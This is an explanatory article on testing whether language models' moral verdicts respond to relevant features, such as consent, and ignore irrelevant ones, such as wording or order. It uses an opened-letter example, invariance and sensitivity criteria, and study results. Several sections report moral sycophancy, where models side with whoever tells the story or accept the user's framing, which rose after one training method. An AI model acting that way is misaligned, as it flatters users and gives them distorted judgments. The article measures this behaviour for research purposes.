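# Morally relevant and irrelevant features as causes of verdict change in language models

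## What it means for a moral verdict to change

A language model may call an act wrong in one description of a case and permissible in another. The second description may include a fact that should affect the verdict, such as the consent of the person affected, or it may differ only in wording or in the order of the considerations. Researchers need to tell these situations apart to assess how well a model judges moral cases, and they usually do this by editing a case and checking how the verdict responds.

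A verdict is the model's answer about a case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "do it". A verdict change is a difference in that answer, or in the probability the model assigns to it, between two versions of a case or two points in a conversation.

### The letter

On Tuesday a letter arrives addressed to Sam's flatmate, who is away until the weekend and has not asked him to deal with her post. Sam is curious, opens it and finds junk mail. Did he do something wrong? This is the base case, and the table lists some edited versions to compare with it.

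| Feature | Base case | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She has not asked him to open her post | She rang that morning and asked him to |
| Intent | He is curious | He is looking for an urgent notice |
| Stakes | The letter is junk mail | The letter sets an eviction deadline that falls before she returns |
| Name | Sam | Tom |
| Weekday | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Wording | "a letter addressed to his flatmate" | "a letter with his flatmate's name on the envelope" |
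| Order | The missing permission comes first, his curiosity second | His curiosity comes first |

Most people would count consent, intent and stakes as morally relevant, meaning that they affect what the verdict should be. They would count the other four features as morally irrelevant.

Sam's intent may not match the stakes. He may open the envelope out of nosiness and find an eviction notice, or look for an urgent notice and find a pizza menu. On many views the contents excuse him only if he had some reason to expect them, so an edit that changes the contents without Sam knowing what they are may justify a smaller change in the verdict than the word "eviction" suggests.

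### How a language model produces a verdict

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is a token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature. The program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the program always takes that token.

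Suppose a model must answer the letter case in one word and gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 and "permissible" 0.3. Two runs of the identical prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. This is the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts differ without any edit. Now suppose an edit lowers the probability of "wrong" to 0.4, which is a large effect. If a researcher runs each version once, the two answers will differ with probability 0.54, not much above the noise floor. One answer per version is therefore weak evidence of whether the edit had an effect. The researcher has to read the probabilities directly, where the model's provider exposes them, or run each version many times and count the answers.

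Probabilities also show the size of a change, which single verdicts do not. If the probability of "wrong" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the change is substantial even though "wrong" is still the more likely answer. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly matters, although it reverses which answer is more likely.

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Each sampled word of that reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next word, so an early accident can carry through to the end. A draft that happens to open with the flatmate's privacy will tend towards "wrong", and one that opens with the harmlessness of junk mail will tend the other way. The probability of a verdict is then an average over all the drafts the model might have written:

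P(verdict | prompt) = Σ P(draft | prompt) × P(verdict | prompt, draft)

Each run contains only one draft, so the probability of "wrong" at the end of that draft may be close to 1 even if the model reaches the opposite verdict on a third of its runs.

Setting the temperature to zero often does not remove the variation, although in theory it should. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how commercial services return different text for the same prompt even at that setting. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation: a service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load on the server. Computers round their results as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a different batch size can change the order. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference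 can determine which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on that token. A model's moral verdict on the same prompt can therefore change with the load on the server. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across hardware, software and levels of numerical precision. They propose storing a model's weights in a compact 16-bit format but doing the arithmetic in 32 bits, which makes the rounding errors smaller.

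### Separate versions and single conversations

"Verdict change" can refer to two different events. In one, a researcher gives a model the base case and the edited case in separate fresh sessions and compares the answers. In the other, the model answers, the user adds a detail ("she'd asked him to open it, by the way"), and the model revises its answer within the same conversation.

"Change" is a slightly loose word when comparing verdicts from fresh sessions. Neither session has access to the other, and the model never holds a view and then gives it up. The comparison shows that the verdict depends on a particular feature of the case, so that if the feature had been different, the verdict would have been too. A revision within a conversation is closer to what people ordinarily mean by changing one's mind.

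Researchers nonetheless use separate versions as evidence about revision, because a conversation changes several things at once. When the user mentions the flatmate's request, the model's input already includes its first answer, and the user has returned to the subject, perhaps sounding dissatisfied. If the verdict then changes from "wrong" to "permissible", the cause may be the consent or the hint that the user wanted another answer. Separate versions remove the first answer and the hint, so that only the consent differs. If the verdict still differs, that is some reason to think the consent caused the revision in the conversation too.

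The inference relies on the assumptions that a fact weighs the same whether it appears in the opening description or three messages later, that the model's earlier answer doesn't influence its later one, and that the user's intervention has no effect beyond the fact it conveys. Any of these assumptions may be false, and the resulting errors can go in opposite directions. One model might stick to its first answer, while another might adopt whatever view the user seems to favour, which is known as sycophancy. There can also be a good reason to treat a late fact differently, since someone who recalls the permission only after hearing that Sam did wrong may have made it up. A sensible check is to compare the model's final verdict with the one it gives when it has all the same facts from the start.

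### No moral difference without some other difference

Comparing versions of a case makes sense only if moral verdicts are supposed to depend on the facts of the case. Philosophers call a precise form of this idea moral supervenience, which holds that two acts, people or situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. R. M. Hare gave the idea its first systematic treatment in 1952. Väyrynen (2016) retells Hare's example in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*. Nobody can call St Francis good and deny that a perfect duplicate of him, with the same character, conduct and circumstances, would be good too. Tristram McPherson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, uses the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement that matched the first in the sum, the method, the customers'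 trust and every consequence could not be right.

Väyrynen writes the principle in its strong form as follows, with the box meaning "necessarily", α standing for the moral properties and β for the non-moral ones:

□(∀F in α)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in β)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

In the letter case, the principle implies that if Sam's act is wrong, then it has some non-moral property, possibly a very complicated one, such that any possible act with that property is also wrong. The second box makes the principle strong. Without it, the principle would compare acts only within one possible world. Franzén notes in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* that Hare, and Simon Blackburn after him, mistook evaluative supervenience for this weaker principle. The distinction matters for experiments on hypothetical cases because the versions of the letter case describe different possible situations, none of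 which need ever have happened, and only the strong principle covers comparisons between them.

These formulations concern moral properties, and some philosophers doubt that there are any. James Klagge's "ascriptive" version, which McPherson also sets out, is about judgments instead. Under this version, people make a mistake if they believe two circumstances are identical in every non-moral respect but still treat them as morally different. This is the useful version for language models because it requires no view on whether moral facts exist. Philosophers disagree about whether the mistake is a false judgment, an unjustified one, a misuse of moral words or itself a moral failing. Hare thought that if someone called one act right and an exactly similar act wrong, listeners would be puzzled and then suspect that the speaker was confused about the words. He argued that this is because moral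 talk serves partly to teach standards to others, who can learn only from a recognisable pattern. Critics reply that the usefulness of consistency doesn't show that the meaning of moral words requires it.

Alison Hills points out that one can imagine a well-meant lie being permissible and can equally imagine it being impermissible, which seems to allow a moral difference without any underlying difference. McPherson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can entertain several candidates without thinking that one plutonium atom might have ten more protons than another. Similarly, when a model divides its probability 70 to 30 on the letter case, the split may only reflect the difficulty of the question. But if the model answers "wrong" on one run and "permissible" on the next about the same case, the two answers cannot both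 be correct.

Some of the edits in the table reword the case or reorder its sentences, which changes the description but not the act described. A model that takes the two descriptions to be equivalent and still gives opposite verdicts violates supervenience, as does a model that gives opposite verdicts on identical prompts. People do this too. Order of presentation sways their judgments about hypothetical moral cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites work by Schwitzgebel and Cushman that found the effect in professional philosophers.

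Supervenience permits a model to condemn Sam on Tuesday and clear him on Thursday, because the two days are different. Such a model behaves as though the day mattered morally. Supervenience also permits the view, in McPherson's example, that everyone ought always to do what one particular person wants. The property G in the formula can be anything, up to a complete description of the world Sam lives in. The philosopher James Griffin accepts that the ethical strictly supervenes on the natural in the cases he discusses, but he finds this claim much less interesting than a tighter one would be, in which the base contained only the properties that help to explain an act's moral status. Such a base would amount to a list of the relevant features, and Griffin doubts that one exists for concepts such as courage.

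Henry Sidgwick required somewhat more than a bare difference between cases to justify different verdicts. He wrote that in matters of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation" to the kind people accept in physical facts, and he used this idea to correct special pleading. Nick Zangwill similarly holds that judging an act wrong commits a person to its being wrong because of some other property it has. By that standard, a verdict that depended on the day of the week would at least need an explanation. Neither philosopher relies on consistency alone to settle what makes an explanation good enough.

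### Treating like cases alike

The same gap appears in legal theory. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took "Treat like cases alike" as the leading precept of justice and added a second half, "and treat different cases differently". In the letter example, the first half requires the same verdict for Sam and Tom, and the second requires a different verdict when Sam had permission than when he did not. But any two people resemble each other in some respects and differ in others. Until someone establishes which respects are relevant, Hart wrote, the precept "must remain an empty form". A law against homicide does no injustice by treating red-haired murderers like the rest, but it would be unjust if it treated the sane and the insane the same. The precept alone doesn't establish that sanity is relevant and hair colour is not.

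Hart thought that a rule's purpose could sometimes settle which features are relevant. If a law exists to relieve poverty, the claimants' need is relevant. Suppose Sam's household has agreed, to protect everyone's privacy, that nobody opens another person's post without permission. Given that purpose, permission is relevant and the day of the week is not. But the agreement can't settle whether it should have made an exception for urgent notices. Hart saw the same limit in law. A judge applying a statute can use it to determine which similarities between cases are relevant, but a critic asking whether the statute is just cannot. On that question, he thought, differences in moral outlook may lead to disagreements that nobody can reconcile.

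In 1982 the law professor Peter Westen went further, arguing that the maxim that likes should be treated alike has meaning only once outside values determine which people and which treatments are alike, and that those values then make the maxim superfluous. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, disagree that it is empty. They formalize the maxim and derive from it both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. But they also find that it decides far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. A maxim with so many unwelcome consequences is no more useful than an empty one for showing that consent matters in the case of Sam's letter and the weekday does not.

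An experimenter who edits the letter case therefore has to get the list of morally relevant features from another source, and people disagree about which features belong on it.

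## Invariance and sensitivity as a joint test of legitimate change

Suppose a researcher's list of morally relevant features for the letter case includes consent but not the weekday. A model that judges the case well should keep its verdict when only the weekday changes, which researchers call invariance. It should also move towards "permissible" when the flatmate has asked Sam to open her post, which is called sensitivity. A verdict change is a legitimate update if a relevant difference caused it and supports the direction of the change.

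### The criterion

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives a chosen verdict, such as "wrong", on case *x*. Let *x*′ be the edited version, and let ε be the largest difference that noise alone would plausibly produce. The criterion has two conditions:

- after an irrelevant edit, |*p*(*x*′) − *p*(*x*)| ≤ ε
- after a relevant edit, *d* × (*p*(*x*′) − *p*(*x*)) > ε

Here *d* is +1 if the new fact supports the verdict and −1 if it counts against the verdict. The flatmate's request counts against "wrong", so *d* is −1. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 therefore gives a value of 0.3.

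Whether a fall of 0.3 is enough depends on how many runs the researcher used to estimate *p*. With 50 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 0.095. If ε is two standard errors, or 0.19, the model passes the sensitivity condition. With ten runs of each version, ε rises to about 0.42, and the model fails. Using few runs therefore makes the sensitivity condition harder to pass and the invariance condition easier, so a researcher who reports invariance has to show that the experiment could have detected a change.

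*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) estimated this noise separately. The study tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) on everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and measured how consistent each model was with itself. The irrelevant edits to these disputes included changes of location, weather or time of day.

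The sensitivity condition needs an exception near the ends of the scale. If *p* is already 0.98, a fact that makes the act worse can add at most 0.02, so the researcher can require only that *p* doesn't fall.

### Origins in software testing

Software testers often have to check programs whose correct output they don't know. One way to do this is metamorphic testing, which checks the relation between two outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a sine program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3.

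In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to language software in a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests make edits that should not change the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about an airline. Its directional expectation tests make edits with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make a sentiment program rate it more positively. The team tested Google's commercial sentiment service in November 2019. The service failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations, and its rating became more positive in 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

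Nobody had to label the tweets beforehand. But without labels, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out, CheckList checks whether two outputs are consistent with each other, not whether either is correct. This limitation is acceptable in ethics, where people dispute the labels anyway.

CheckList's directional tests for sentiment were weaker than the sensitivity condition above. A program failed only if its rating moved the wrong way by more than 0.1, so a program that ignored the insult would have passed. A test of moral sensitivity has to require some movement, because it should catch faults such as ignoring consent.

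### The argument from an irrelevant edit

The reasoning behind the invariance condition runs as follows:

1. A verdict on a case should depend only on the case's morally relevant features.
2. The edit changed only irrelevant features.
3. The edit changed the model's verdict by more than noise.
4. So the model's verdict depends on something it should not depend on.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton makes a similar argument about people in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016). Her example is a runaway trolley that someone can divert from five workmen towards one. People tend to judge the act more harshly when the description mentions killing the one than when it mentions saving the five. Since the wording makes no moral difference, someone who would call the act wrong under the first description and right under the second must be mistaken in one of the two judgments.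 In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) compare a model that changes its verdict in this way to one that answers 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is apt, except that it is obvious which arithmetic answer is wrong, while a pair of conflicting moral verdicts doesn't show which one to correct.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since an irrelevant feature is one that should make no difference to the verdict. Its main weakness is in cases where either answer would be acceptable, discussed below.

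Premise 2 is false more often than it seems, because a new wording can carry new information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of a doctor who describes a treatment as having an "85% survival rate" or a "15% mortality rate". Each description implies the other, but speakers tend to choose the positive one when they think well of what they are describing. A patient who hears about survival therefore has some reason to believe that the treatment compares well with the alternatives. In one of their experiments, just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. The rewording of the letter case has a similar problem, because "a letter with his flatmate's name on the envelope" might suggest that the contents concern somebody else, while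 "a letter addressed to his flatmate" does not.

Changing who acts is even harder to classify as morally relevant or irrelevant. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked people whether an agent was morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the agent was "you" and 53% when the agent was "Jim". Philosophers shifted in the opposite direction, from 36% for "you" to 9% for "Jim". Some philosophers treat the agent's identity as irrelevant here. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is, because people know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and how the act would affect them, but know none of this about Jim.

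Daniel Kahneman proposed that the person who responded to two versions of a problem should decide, after seeing both, whether the difference between them justifies different choices. A researcher can similarly show a model both versions and ask whether the difference matters morally. If the model answers no, its differing verdicts are inconsistent by its own standard. But this answer is also a model output, so it too may vary with the wording of the question.

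Premise 3 requires care with averages, because a difference between two groups shows only the net change. If a new description would switch 30 people in 100 from "right" to "wrong" and 10 the other way, the groups would differ by 20 points although 40 people changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton treats the net difference as the share of people whose answer depended on the description. If 90% call an act right under one description and 20% under another, she reasons that the description determined the answer for 70%. She finds that about 80% of the judgments in published studies would have stayed the same, which she thinks is reliable enough for people to be justified, at least initially, in trusting them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves establish the extent of the effect, and they gave both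 versions to the same people.

If a change of weekday raises a model's probability of "wrong" by 0.2 in half of the cases and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the average change is zero even though the model fails on every case. Researchers should therefore apply the criterion to each case before averaging.

### Why each half needs the other

The table shows the probability of "wrong" that four imaginary models give in the letter case.

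| Model | Base case | Thursday instead of Tuesday | Flatmate asked him to open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jumpy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Harsh | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The constant model is perfectly invariant but useless as a judge. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) concede that a model could pass their own invariance test with generic, template-like answers. The jumpy model responds to consent in the right direction, but it responds almost as strongly to the day of the week, so its response to consent is poor evidence that it distinguishes consent from anything else.

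Too much invariance can be hard to notice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes classifiers so robust that their output stays the same even when an edit changes what the input means. Such classifiers can still score well on ordinary tests if the feature that defines the right answer usually appears alongside other features the model can use. In stories about opened letters, for instance, people who lack permission may also tend to act "secretly". A model that relied on the word "secretly" would get most of those stories right, and its error would show up only in stories edited to change the permission but keep the word.

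The harsh model satisfies both conditions and is still wrong. It usually condemns Sam for opening a letter that his flatmate asked him to open. Passing the joint test shows that a model's verdicts respond in the expected directions to the features on the researcher's list, but the model's standard can still be far too strict. McDonald et al. (2021) note a similar limit in research on human judgment. Experiments can show that a process is unreliable, to the extent that factors both sides consider irrelevant affect its results, but they cannot show that a moral belief is justified.

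Before treating an unchanged verdict as a failure of sensitivity, a researcher needs some reason to think that the feature matters enough in that particular case to change the verdict. The argument above needs no comparable premise. A relevant fact may fail to change a verdict because stronger considerations outweigh it or because the verdict was already settled. If Sam opened the letter to blackmail his flatmate, the act is wrong whether the letter is junk mail or a bank statement.

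### A model trained to be more consistent

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind started from the idea that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. They rewarded a small model, Gemma-4 4B, for good moral arguments, and reported that it became more consistent without judging better.

The training dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical formulas. A solver then checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone and that no action could fulfil both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The researchers paired each of these with each of five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 prompts.

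The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged the quality of the arguments in all 28 pairs of answers, taking each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The reward was based on the results of these comparisons, with a penalty for length. The training signal applied only to the visible answers, not to the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. To check the model's judgments, the researchers compared its preferences with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. Before training, the model agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time on pairs where it preferred the same argument in both orders.

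Training made the answers more categorical. "Must" and "should" became more common, and "because" and "though" became rarer. The researchers then tested the model on three datasets that it had not trained on. MoralChoice contains scenarios with two options, ELEPHANT contains posts from people asking for advice, and MORABLES contains fables, for each of which the model has to pick the right moral from five options.

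| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Verdict flips when the options swap places, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Moral sycophancy on advice posts | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Indirect answers on advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

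The flip rate on ambiguous scenarios fell by more than half, but the model's judgment stayed the same or got worse on the other measures. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can make verdicts more consistent under reordering without improving the moral judgment that consistency is supposed to indicate. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to do so in the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt.

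The measures of judgment test different things. Moral sycophancy here means siding with whoever tells the story, even when the model is given the same conflict from each side in turn. This is a failure of invariance, because who narrates should not determine who was right. The flat sycophancy score therefore shows that a model can become invariant to one irrelevant feature without becoming invariant to another. The fable task comes closer to testing correctness, but picking the moral of a fable partly tests reading comprehension, and the loss was about three points. None of the measures tests whether verdicts move in the right direction when a relevant fact changes.

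Part of the fall in flips may also come from decisiveness alone, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a more decisive model flips less often by chance. If a model chooses one option with probability 0.8 in either order, its noise floor is 32%. Raising that probability to 0.95 lowers the floor to 9.5%, even though order has no effect in either case. A researcher who looked only at flips would mistake this for a gain in invariance.

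The pattern recurred in two variants, one trained on synthetic dilemmas and one that applied the training signal to the model's reasoning as well. Both kept most of the gain in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main version, by 4.6 and 3.7 points respectively. Consistency was also easy to get without training. When the researchers put four randomly chosen examples into the original model's prompt, its flip rate on ambiguous scenarios fell to 4.3%, but it accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of the advice posts.

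The experiment used only one small model, with a single run of each version. The figures for acceptance of the user's framing also depend heavily on which model does the scoring. The table gives the model's own scores, whereas the larger Gemma model scored 54.3% of answers as accepting the framing before training and 58.6% after. Both scorers recorded a rise, so the rise is more reliable than the exact figures. A larger model might respond differently to the same training, but this one case is enough to show that the two properties do not always improve together.

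### Close calls

Most of the flips in that experiment occurred on ambiguous scenarios, which suggests an objection to the invariance condition. Suppose Sam has one free afternoon and could permissibly either help his flatmate move house or visit his grandmother. If a model recommends whichever option the question mentions first, an irrelevant feature has changed its answer, but neither recommendation is bad advice.

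McKenzie and colleagues defend people's choices on these grounds. They see no good reason to accept the assumption, behind the usual demand for consistency, that a rational person's values rank every pair of options. Suppose someone counts one point of a first quality as worth between two and three points of a second, and their values are no more precise than that. An option that scores 5 and 5 beats one that scores 4 and 6 at any weight in that range. Against an option that scores 4 and 7.5, it wins if the weight is above 2.5 and loses if it is below. The person's values don't determine which of these two options is better, so the choice has to be arbitrary, and it isn't an error if the wording happens to influence it.

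Their argument is about preferences, and it applies to moral verdicts only if morality also leaves some options unranked. Someone who thinks that every dilemma has exactly one right answer will reject it. For everyone else the objection is sound, but it covers only verdicts that can be arbitrary picks, such as "Visit your grandmother." It doesn't cover "It would be wrong not to visit your grandmother," which is a claim about the alternative. If a model gives that verdict with the options in one order and the opposite verdict with them in the other, at least one of the two is false.

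A defender of the model also needs evidence, apart from the flip itself, that the case is close. Disagreement among people is not enough, because opinion can be divided without depending on the order of the cases. In one study that Demaree-Cotton surveys, just under half of the participants accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and the order made no significant difference to that figure. A better check is to improve one option slightly. If the two options are exactly equal in value, any improvement should decide the matter, but if they are unranked, a small improvement may leave the choice open. So if the grandmother adds that there will be cake, and the model's recommendation still depends on the order, the options may be unranked. A model that doesn't respond to a slight relevant edit in such a case has not made a mistake, and the sensitivity condition has to allow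 for that.

Recommendations that are harmless individually can still form an objectionable pattern. If a model always recommends the first option, whoever orders the options decides the outcome. A user who takes the recommendation for a considered judgment would want to know that it depended on the order.

### Stated confidence

One way to handle close calls is to test the model's stated confidence as well as its verdict. Suppose a model recommends the visit with 55% confidence when the options are listed in one order, and the move with 55% confidence when they are listed in the other. The verdict has flipped, but the model's confidence in the visit has fallen only from 55% to 45%, so it has treated the case as close both times. If it were instead 95% confident in each recommendation, its confidence in the visit would fall from 95% to 5%, and it would have presented an arbitrary choice as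 obvious both times.

When both options are permissible, a model can be certain of that, so its confidence in one option over the other is the wrong thing to measure. The researcher should offer "either is permissible" as a possible response and ask how confident the model is in the response it gives. A flip between two recommendations matters much less if the model reliably responds that either is permissible.

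Stated confidence needs the same joint test as a verdict. A model that reports 55% confidence in every case is perfectly invariant, so the test must also check that confidence rises when a case becomes clearer. Stated confidence may also not match the model's behaviour. For example, a model can describe the answer as obvious on every run while its verdicts split 70 to 30. The DeepMind experiment gives some reason for caution, because training made the small model's tone far more decisive but hardly improved its ability to recognise ambiguous cases. Its indirect answers fell by three quarters, while the share of ambiguous scenarios it recognised as ambiguous rose only from 16.0% to 19.1%.

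The invariance and sensitivity tests are both worth running. A flipped verdict is a serious fault if the model was confident, but a minor one at most if the model described the case as close.

### The size of a change

The criterion requires a relevant edit to move the verdict in the right direction by more than noise, but does not specify how far. An exact target would be hard to defend. If a person's values determine only a range for the weight of privacy, those values cannot settle whether a fact about privacy should lower the probability of "wrong" by 0.3 or 0.4.

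The probability of a verdict also does not measure how wrong a model judges an act to be. Opening a flatmate's junk mail out of curiosity and opening her medical results to mock her may both be wrong, and a model could rightly answer "wrong" every time in both cases. *p* would then be 1 for both acts, even though the second is much worse. A researcher who wants to know whether a model responds to how bad an act is should ask it to rate the act's severity.

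Researchers can still judge the size of some changes. When a fact settles the question, they can check whether the model reaches the verdict that the fact supports. The flatmate's request should change the verdict in the letter case to "permissible", so the fall in the harsh model's probability of "wrong" from 0.98 to 0.75 is too small. Researchers can also compare the effects of different edits. An explicit request to open the letter should lower the probability of "wrong" at least as much as a remark that the flatmate once let Sam open a parcel, and either should have more effect than a change of weekday. These comparisons only require ranking the edits, and people can often agree on a ranking even when they would give different weights to consent.

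## Minimal pairs and how they isolate a cause

The joint test requires edits that change only one feature of a case. Two versions that differ in this way form a minimal pair, a term from linguistics, where "pat" and "bat" differ in a single sound. If a model's verdicts on the two versions differ by more than noise, the feature is the likely cause. The same comparison is harder in psychology because people remember the first version when they read the second, but a language model can answer each version in a fresh session.

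### Building a pair

To test consent in the letter case, for example, the researcher first writes down the prediction that permission should lower the probability of "wrong", so that the results cannot influence the prediction.

In a good minimal pair, the flatmate asks Sam "to collect her post" in the base case and "to open her post" in the edited version. Both requests have the same grammar and number of words, but only the second gives Sam permission to open the post. This pair is better than one made by deleting "not" from "has not asked him to open her post". That edit also changes a single word, but it leaves a negation in only one version, and a model might overlook it.

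Length matters because extra words may affect a verdict regardless of their content. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built the Contextual MoralChoice dataset by adding stakes, emotion or family ties to published dilemmas. Their base cases average 36 words and the emotional versions 49, so part of any shift in verdict could come from the added detail rather than the emotion. If a feature can't be added without extra words, the researcher can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the base case.

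People who don't know the hypothesis should then read the pair and say how the versions differ and which act is worse. Whoever wrote the pair can't easily judge this, because they know what the edit is supposed to mean. A reader might notice that a flatmate who wants her post opened is probably expecting something urgent, in which case the edit has changed the stakes as well as the consent.

Each version goes to the model in a fresh session, with the same question and settings. Alternating between the versions also helps, because server load or an unannounced update could otherwise affect one more than the other.

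The order of the answer options also has to be controlled. Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 72% of runs when the question lists "wrong" first and in 52% when it lists "permissible" first. A researcher who used one order for the base case and the other for the edited version would find a 20-point difference even if the edit had no effect. Using each order for half the runs of each version would give 62% for both. Sauter and Schirmer also varied the form of the question. They used three forms, two orders and ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 60 runs per version.

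Studies also need a rule for scoring refusals. If a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma under one form of the question, Sauter and Schirmer set its probability for that form to 0.5. If a model never chooses the rule-breaking option in the base case, and in the edited version refuses one of the three forms but still never chooses that option, its average rises from 0 to about 0.17. Refused and invalid answers made up less than 5% of answers for most of their models, but a study with more refusals should count them as a separate outcome.

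### Measuring the difference

For case *i*, the paired shift, which Sauter and Schirmer call the contextual preference shift, is the change in the probability *p* of a chosen verdict from the base case to the edited version:

Δᵢ = *p*(*x*ᵢ′) − *p*(*x*ᵢ)

The average over *N* cases is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

AMCE = (1/*N*) Σ Δᵢ

The name comes from conjoint experiments, which study preferences that depend on several attributes at once. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* introduces the method. Respondents might choose between two political candidates whose age, party and experience the researcher varies at random. The AMCE of party is the average change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when the party changes, taken over all combinations of age and experience. With minimal pairs, the average is over the cases the researcher has written, so an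 AMCE for consent from cases about post and parcels may not hold for medical cases. It also doesn't show whether consent matters more in some cases than in others.

The flip rate counts reversals. If *v*(*x*) is the more probable verdict on a case, and the bracket below equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree, then:

Flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ [*v*(*x*ᵢ′) ≠ *v*(*x*ᵢ)]

A flip rate depends heavily on how many base cases were close before the edit. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report the boundary mass, the share of base cases in which *p* lies within a chosen distance of 0.5. When both figures are high, small effects may account for many of the flips. A high flip rate with a low boundary mass means the edits overturned clear verdicts.

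The three measures need different amounts of data. With 60 runs of each version and probabilities near 0.5, the standard error of one paired shift is √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60), or about 0.09, so a shift of 0.1 in a single case is indistinguishable from noise. Sauter and Schirmer added consequences to 269 dilemmas. Averaged over that many cases, random variation between runs contributes a standard error of less than 0.006. A study can therefore estimate a feature's average effect precisely without showing which individual cases the feature affected.

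### The noise floor in practice

Flip rates mean little without the noise floor, which is how often a model's verdict changes when the same prompt is run again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* measured this floor for its four models by running each original Reddit dispute three times.

| Model | Three runs not all identical | Flips after irrelevant surface edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
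| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% |

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* concludes from the averages that the surface edits had largely the same effect as noise. This is less convincing for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts flipped at almost twice the rate of its noise floor.

The two columns also measure disagreement differently. The floor is how often three runs of the same dispute fail to agree, while a flip is counted when one run of the edited dispute differs from the majority verdict of three runs of the original. If a run gives one of two possible verdicts with probability *p*, three runs fail to agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), but two runs disagree with probability only 2*p*(1 − *p*). Noise alone would make a single run differ from a majority verdict even less often. A floor measured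 the same way as the flips would therefore be lower than the published one, so the surface edits probably did have a small effect, at least on GPT-4.1.

### The letter case in figures

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 62% of runs on the base case, in 51% when the text mentions Sam's curiosity before the missing permission, and in 8% when the flatmate has asked him to open her post.

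| Version | "Wrong" | Paired shift | Standard errors, 100 runs each | Standard errors, 400 runs each | Chance that one run differs from one run of the base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 62% | | | | 47% |
| Considerations reversed | 51% | −0.11 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 50% |
| Consent added | 8% | −0.54 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 60% |

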